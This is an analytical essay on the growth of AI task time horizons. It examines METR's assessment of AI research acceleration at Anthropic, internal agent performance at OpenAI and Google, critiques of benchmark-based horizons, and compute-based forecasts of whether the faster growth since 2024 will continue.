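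Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which one would need to separate the effect of AI assistance from the effect of RL.

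METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's statements were less clear than METR's. In a public report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

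The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI as a risk threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore had a reason to report slightly less than a doubling, but its stock-market listing that autumn also gave it a reason to show fast progress.

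### How much faster researchers would have to work

Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The first step is that better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is the other. Let $g_a$ be the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and $g_c$ the yearly growth in training compute, both as logarithms. If overall progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

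$$\frac{2(g_a+g_c)-g_c}{g_a} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

If efficiency improves sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold, the factor is about 2.8. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in one day, because each further improvement is harder to find.

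Some Anthropic staff put the speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls in October. METR gave these answers little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

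Estimates from the spring were much lower. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected the multiple to reach 2.5 a year later. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, inferred a speed-up of more than two from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

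Kwa's figure is a minimum, and the survey was not limited to Anthropic, so neither contradicts a factor of 10 in October. But under Cotra's assumptions, AI assistance could not have doubled the pace of progress if Anthropic's researchers were still only two or three times as productive as before. Either their productivity rose very quickly over the summer, or something other than AI assistance contributed more to the faster pace than METR thinks.

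### Why RL could still be part of the cause

AI-assisted research cannot explain how the fast growth in time horizons began. As nostalgebraist points out, the growth started in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. AI assistance could explain why growth stayed fast later, as the cheap RL scale-ups ran out.

Anthropic may also simply have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. As nostalgebraist notes, Anthropic's change of pace is also visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, without using the AECI or any internal models. If coding agents had caused a second, separate doubling of the pace, one might expect the industry's best scores to be rising at four times their original rate by now, but they are not.

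METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This is good evidence against a sudden increase in total compute as the cause, but weaker evidence against an increase in RL compute. If RL's share is small, a company can greatly increase it and barely change the total. METR saw how much compute went to each area, so it may have been able to rule this out, but readers of the redacted version cannot.

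The two causes also overlap. Researchers can use AI to write practice tasks, find flawed rewards and repair training code, and the benefit reaches the next model through RL. An AI assistant that doubled the supply of good tasks would have sped up research, but the gain would disappear if the company stopped doing RL. Kaplan's view that algorithms have mattered more than compute is as consistent with AI improving RL in this way as it is with progress outside RL.

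### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, where it's clear what counts as success. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML. It cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up. RL is harder to apply to such work. For example, it may take months to find out whether a researcher's choice of a new direction was good.

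In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave models two kinds of task that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

These failures have little to do with task length. Scoring an argument probably takes a person minutes, while the same models complete programming tasks that take people many hours. A model could therefore remain poor at deciding what is worth doing even as its horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling.

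Two tasks are too few to show how far the weakness extends, and measuring how fast models are improving would take more than one round of results. The evaluation-design task is especially uninformative about growth, because designs can get much better before any is useful enough to raise the score above zero. A score of zero is also less bad if METR's staff would rarely find a capable outside researcher's proposal useful.

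### Everyday research at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how well agents do the work their own staff give them. This work is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is, because staff don't choose it based on whether a program can score it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents were doing about three workdays' work for every workday of a human researcher. This ratio measures activity, and three days of an agent's work may be worth much less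 than three days of a person's.

OpenAI's more detailed November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers agent use, research activity and coding output. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Programs can test much of that software, so whether work can be checked automatically does not fully explain where agents do well.

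The two reports are compatible, because an agent can do several days' work with a person directing it and still fail more than half of much shorter tasks when it works alone. OpenAI had announced its September goal a year in advance, which gave it a reason to conclude that it had met it. The November figures are easier to believe because they are less flattering.

The heaviest users of coding agents within OpenAI spent up to $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen. At $120 an hour, that would buy about 190 hours of human work. One person can run many agents at once, so this is consistent with the low cost ratios in METR's records, but it suggests that using agents for research can be expensive even when each task is cheap.

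Google reports less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, although it is automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This conclusion is part of Google's case that the model is safe, so Google has an interest in it too. The difference could also be real, since the companies have different models and may use them differently.

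### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the internal data contradict extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam compares the 80% time horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work with much longer benchmark-based estimates, which convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. The comparison also includes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

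| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the index score of the matching model | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From the best index score on September 1, 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row is based on the same internal figures, the benchmark-based estimates for the matching models are between six and seven hours.

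Naam attributes the gap mainly to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to score these tasks, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier work people do in practice. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

### What else could explain the gap

Naam's critics raised three objections, which concern impossible tasks, the choice of index, and differences between companies. Impossible tasks can matter a great deal when the threshold is 80% success. Nearly all of METR's tasks have a known human completion time, so somebody can do them, but real requests may be impossible because the instructions are wrong, the data are missing, or the idea being tested does not work.

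Suppose a fraction $u$ of tasks is impossible and METR's logistic curve describes the rest. The task length $t$ at which a model's overall success rate is $s$ then satisfies

$$\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{s}{1-u-s}$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% horizon on the tasks that can be done. With $\beta = 1$ and $h$ at four hours, even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the measured 80% horizon:

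| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | None |

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this explanation. If 15% of its tasks were impossible and the horizon on the rest were 3.3 hours, agents would complete 46% of tasks of about three hours and have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. This is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can usually match two observations. With no impossible tasks, a $\beta$ of about 0.6 would fit just as well and would mean that agents are unreliable even on short everyday tasks.

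If the first of these explanations is right, the 80% horizon on feasible tasks would be about 50 minutes. Impossible tasks would then account for a factor of four in the 33-fold gap, reducing it to about eightfold.

Much of the remaining gap could arise because the two figures are based on different people's working times. METR times capable newcomers, while the times for OpenAI's tasks presumably reflect what its own researchers would need. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on METR's own software. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider 50 minutes would take a newcomer between 4 and 15 hours, which includes the benchmark-based estimate of six to seven hours. Their comparison covered only five issues, so the right factor for OpenAI's work could be quite different.

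The index is another source of error, because Naam's benchmark figures are not METR measurements. If $\beta = 1$, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 107 hours, but METR trusts its TH1.1 measurements only up to 16 hours. The gap may therefore come partly from the conversion of index scores, which is not evidence about METR's direct results.

If Anthropic is far ahead, that would affect the comparison with the best model more than the comparison with matching models. It could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133, but not why it is already 33. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's. Benchmark scores can also overstate the abilities of some companies' models more than others'. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, reports that users said Gemini 4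 struggled in real-world use despite impressive scores, which Google disputes.

None of these objections explains why OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly. A constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference between insiders and newcomers, would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month and leave its growth rate unchanged. Naam's evidence of slow growth matters more than the 33-fold gap for judging whether growth can continue.

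This evidence is still limited, because METR's trend predicts only a little more than one doubling between June and October, and staff may have changed what they asked agents to do. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers assign harder tasks as soon as agents can do easier ones, the measured horizon can stay almost flat while the agents improve. Repeating a fixed sample of staff tasks with each new model would separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks.

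## Forecasting models: what each explanation implies for the next several years

Over three years, time horizons would grow about 1,000-fold at the recent pace but only about 35-fold at the pace before 2024. Which figure is closer depends on what caused the faster growth. If the cause was a cheap, one-time increase in RL compute, growth should slow, but the gains already made should remain. If AI now does enough of the work in AI research, growth may not slow. Fast growth through 2026 is only weak evidence that gains from RL will continue, because companies still had room to scale up RL at the start of that year.

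Forecasting a slowdown requires a model of what would cause it, because fitting another curve to the trend doesn't help much. METR avoids S-shaped curves because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Horizons that grow in step with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a model from two equations. In the first, the time horizon $h$ depends on effective compute:

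$$h = F(AC)$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. $F$ can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger $\lambda$ means that extra experiments speed up progress more, and a larger $b$ means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. The equation leaves out the researchers themselves, on the assumption that compute is what limits them.

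Let $g$ stand for yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. The first equation then gives

$$g_h = \epsilon\,(g_A + g_C)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{b}$. This ratio is constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ and $A^{b}$ grow at the same rate, which means that $g_A = (\lambda/b)\,g_E$. When experimental compute grows quickly, algorithmic progress settles at this rate within months. If training and experiments also take constant shares of total research compute $K$, then

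$$g_h = \epsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{b}\right)g_K$$

Whitfill and colleagues next use the historical record. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so $\epsilon$ must have been constant too. Growth in horizons is then proportional to growth in compute:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

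If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so if its compute only doubled in a year, its models' horizons would roughly double too.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If $\epsilon$ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

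The regression used one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation ($R^2$ = 0.906), but the trend flattened for the largest models.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so larger models saw less text per parameter. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same pre-training loss. $R^2$ then rose to 0.949. The estimated slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. That is similar to several earlier estimates for the same increase in RL compute.

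The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, neither of them trained with RL to reason at length. It supports a steady link between horizons and pre-training compute but provides no evidence that the same link holds for RL. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, partly because other theories also predict a constant slope.

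### Why the longest horizons slip the most

To project horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news outlet The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, the date the old trend implies, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

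A simpler version of the calculation shows why a modest slowdown can cause such long delays. Suppose a milestone is $L$ years away at the original growth rate, and growth then falls to a fraction $f$ of that rate. The milestone arrives $L(1/f - 1)$ years late. If growth falls to a third of the original rate, each remaining year of progress takes three years, which adds two years of delay.

| Milestone | Years left at the old pace when growth slows | Delay if growth falls to a third | Delay in the projection |
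|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% reliability | 1.0 | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| One month at 50% reliability | 2.2 | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| One month at 80% reliability | 3.4 | 6.8 years | 7 years |

The one-third rate and the one-year starting point are rough values that reproduce the projection. The spacing between rows comes from the old trend. On that trend, a horizon takes about 14 months to grow from a week to a month, and the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about the same amount of time.

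The delays are longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. A curve that allows for this fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better ($R^2$ = 0.972), and with it the forecast delay in reaching the one-week horizon is seven years instead of two. The five extra years depend on the largest models in two families, which is little evidence for such a large change.

The one-week milestone has arrived early. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring a one-month horizon by about April 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. The slowdown would then delay much longer horizons instead.

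### What the faster growth since 2024 does to the model

The derivation depends on steady growth, which the data since 2024 do not show. The model can accommodate the faster pace only if algorithms improved extraordinarily quickly. Rearranging its equations gives

$$g_A = \frac{g_h}{\epsilon} - g_C$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the older data that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If $\epsilon$ is the same and training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency must improve about 40-fold a year for task horizons to double every 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues estimated only a sixfold annual improvement for AI in general.

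Efficiency may have improved that fast on long software tasks, or RL may have made horizons more sensitive to compute. If the new relationship between compute and horizons is permanent, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. If it was a temporary effect of RL, the doubling time would first return to about seven months, and halving compute growth would then lengthen it to 14.

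The model has no separate RL stage, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Moving compute from pre-training to RL leaves $C$ unchanged, although OpenAI's early reasoning models improved greatly with little extra training compute. In the model, that gain can only count as better algorithms, which should come from more experimental compute. Yet in the paper's data, OpenAI's research compute kept growing at about its old rate.

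With an RL stage added, there would be two slowdowns. The first would come when RL compute can no longer outgrow total compute. In the earlier calculation, this lengthened the doubling time only from 3.6 months to 4.6, because total compute kept growing and algorithms kept improving. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues project would come later and could be larger, because slower growth in total compute holds back both training and the search for better algorithms.

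### When AI does part of the research

The model leaves out research labour, so it also excludes any feedback from AI systems that speed up AI research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on both researchers and experimental compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

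That result changes if AI adds to the workforce. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the appendix's values imply that effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the same rate. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers had become about ten times as productive by October 2026, which would be enough for more than one year. But a 6.7-fold gain would be needed every year, and the estimate is very uncertain.

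AI's contribution to progress has already grown fast enough to surprise forecasters who expected it to be large. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

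Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that if labour alone has made progress almost twice as fast, compute for experiments can't be as tight a limit as the main model assumes. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck a little later. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions make this finding hard to weigh. The compute model may therefore be too pessimistic about 2027 but still useful for later years.

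### Three paths from a 24-hour horizon

The table starts from an illustrative 50% horizon of 24 hours and extends it for 36 months. On the middle path, growth stays fast for one more year and then returns to the earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | 242 hours | 2,440 hours | 24,600 hours | About 1,000 times |
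| 3.6 months for a year, then 7 months | 242 hours | 794 hours | 2,600 hours | About 110 times |
| 7 months throughout | 79 hours | 258 hours | 848 hours | About 35 times |

At METR's 167 working hours a month, the final horizons are about 12 years, 16 months and 5 months.

The top path requires something to replace the cheap growth in RL compute, such as faster algorithmic progress or more research by AI. The middle path fits the view that RL caused the speed-up and its gains are about to run out. If the doubling time lengthens only to 4.6 months when the RL scale-up ends, horizons would grow about 230-fold in three years, to 2.7 years of work. The bottom path would require the slowdown to begin immediately.

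The totals are very sensitive to the doubling time. If it were 10% longer than 3.6 months, three years of growth would be about 550-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

Small changes in doubling time have an even larger effect when they accumulate. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, horizons would grow about 150-fold in three years. If each took 10% less time, they would grow 1,000-fold in 23 months, and the formula would give an infinite horizon at 36 months. The infinity isn't a realistic forecast, but it shows that even a little feedback makes a three-year extrapolation useless.

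It is also unclear what a horizon of several thousand hours would mean. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a year-long project can usually be split into smaller pieces. Cotra suggests that AI systems that reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make continuous progress on much larger projects, with some managing others. Measured horizons could then suddenly grow much faster than the trend. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

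Reliability could also lag behind growth in 50% horizons. For software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons closer to hours or days. A model with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and a 90% horizon of 10 hours would still fail one in ten 10-hour tasks. The slope $\beta$ of its logistic curve, as METR fits it, would be about 0.4, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

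### The lead that a temporary boost leaves behind

A return to the old growth rate would not undo the gains from the fast period. If horizons double every $d_1$ months for $T$ months instead of every $d_2$ months, they end up longer by a factor of

$$2^{T(1/d_1-1/d_2)}$$

If task horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, they double 6.9 times, compared with 3.4 times at a doubling time of seven months. They end up 10.8 times as long as they would have been on the slower trend. If growth then returns to the seven-month trend, that ratio persists, and every later milestone arrives two years earlier than it otherwise would have.

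Based on the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, a lead of this size is equivalent to about 190 times more training compute. Companies achieved it without a matching rise in total compute, which suggests that horizons depend less on total compute than the steady trend before 2024 implied. Forecasters who correctly predict a slowdown could still greatly underestimate future horizons if they extend the pre-2024 trend line without shifting it up to include this lead.

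The lead would shrink if growth fell below the old rate for a while. This could happen if RL had mainly brought forward gains that better pre-training would have produced anyway, or if companies had neglected other research while RL was cheap to scale. OpenAI's faster improvement in pre-training loss since February 2026 is some evidence against the second possibility.

### How forecasts for 2026 fared

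On January 14, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Two doublings a year, the rate Cotra had in mind, would raise that to 20 hours. She went slightly higher because growth might have sped up.

Cotra withdrew the forecast in March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once, including four on every attempt. Human completion times were measured for only five of the 19 tasks and estimated for the rest. Cotra now expected the horizon on similar tasks to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

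Cotra's footnotes show that the choice of trend caused most of the error. From a five-hour task horizon in January, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours by the end of the year, the roughly four-month doubling time since 2024 gives 43, and the 3.5-month doubling time of 2025 alone gives 54. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven years.

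A 40-hour horizon for Astra in September would already be at the 80th percentile of the January forecast. One more doubling by the end of December would bring the longest horizon to about 80 hours. That would be somewhat below the March forecast, but the difference is well within the measurement error.

Another forecast from early 2026 predicted that growth would slow as RL took up a sizable share of compute. In one of its scenarios, the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year. The trend shows no sign of this, but a gradual slowdown is harder to rule out than an abrupt one. If the doubling time had risen steadily from 3.5 months in January towards seven in December, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes would have grown to about 24 hours by mid-September. At a constant 3.5 months, it would have reached about 36 hours. Astra's horizon of roughly a working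 week fits the constant pace better, but the two predictions differ by a factor of only 1.5, and METR measured the two models on different task suites.

In the February discussion published by Tremlett and Ord, Ord made a more cautious forecast of only a slight slowdown in 2026. No slowdown is visible so far, but a small one would not show up in the data. Raising the doubling time from 3.6 months to four would shorten the horizon after a year by only about 21%, far less than the uncertainty in any leading model's estimated horizon.

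Ord also thought METR's horizons might keep rising because companies spent more on inference, which a benchmark that ignores cost would not show. METR's run records give little support to this, since cost ratios did not rise as horizons grew. The evidence better supports his expectation that companies would look for more gains in pre-training. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster that month, although pre-training's share of compute continued to shrink.

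All these forecasts concern benchmark tasks. Naam reports slower growth on OpenAI's internal work, so forecasters who underestimated growth in METR's measurements did not necessarily underestimate it in everyday research.

### How much a fast 2026 counts against exhaustion

In the February discussion, Ben West, who co-wrote METR's original study, asked Ord whether straight-line progress through the end of 2026 would show that companies had found a new source of growth. Ord replied that RL compute still had room to grow about a hundredfold. On this view, progress in 2026 could still be fast even if the gains from RL were running out.

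A fast 2026 would be stronger evidence against the view that RL's gains will soon run out if there was little room left for cheap scale-ups in January. As an illustration, suppose someone starts the year giving that view a 50% chance and thinks a fast year is 90% likely if it is wrong. If the room for cheap scale-ups was already gone, a fast year might have been only 20% likely if the view is right, so seeing one should lower their belief in it from 50% to 18%. If there was still room for a hundredfold increase, a fast year might have been 70% likely even if the view is right, and their belief should fall only to 44%.

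From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Astra, the longest horizon doubled about 2.9 times in ten months. On OpenAI's early training curves, ten times more RL compute produces about one doubling. Even if companies had used the whole hundredfold increase in those ten months, it would explain only about two of the 2.9 doublings. Better RL methods, pre-training or research by AI must then have supplied the rest, unless RL works much better on long software tasks than on competition mathematics. This weakens the claim that horizons will return to the old pace as soon as RL compute stops growing quickly, but not the claim that RL compute has little room left to grow.

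Growth in 2027 will be a better test, because the largest companies seem to have already made most of the cheap increases in reinforcement-learning compute. From 40 hours in September 2026, the longest horizon would grow to about 720 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but to only about 180 hours if it doubled every seven months. METR should be able to detect that fourfold difference, provided it can build and time enough tasks that take people several months.
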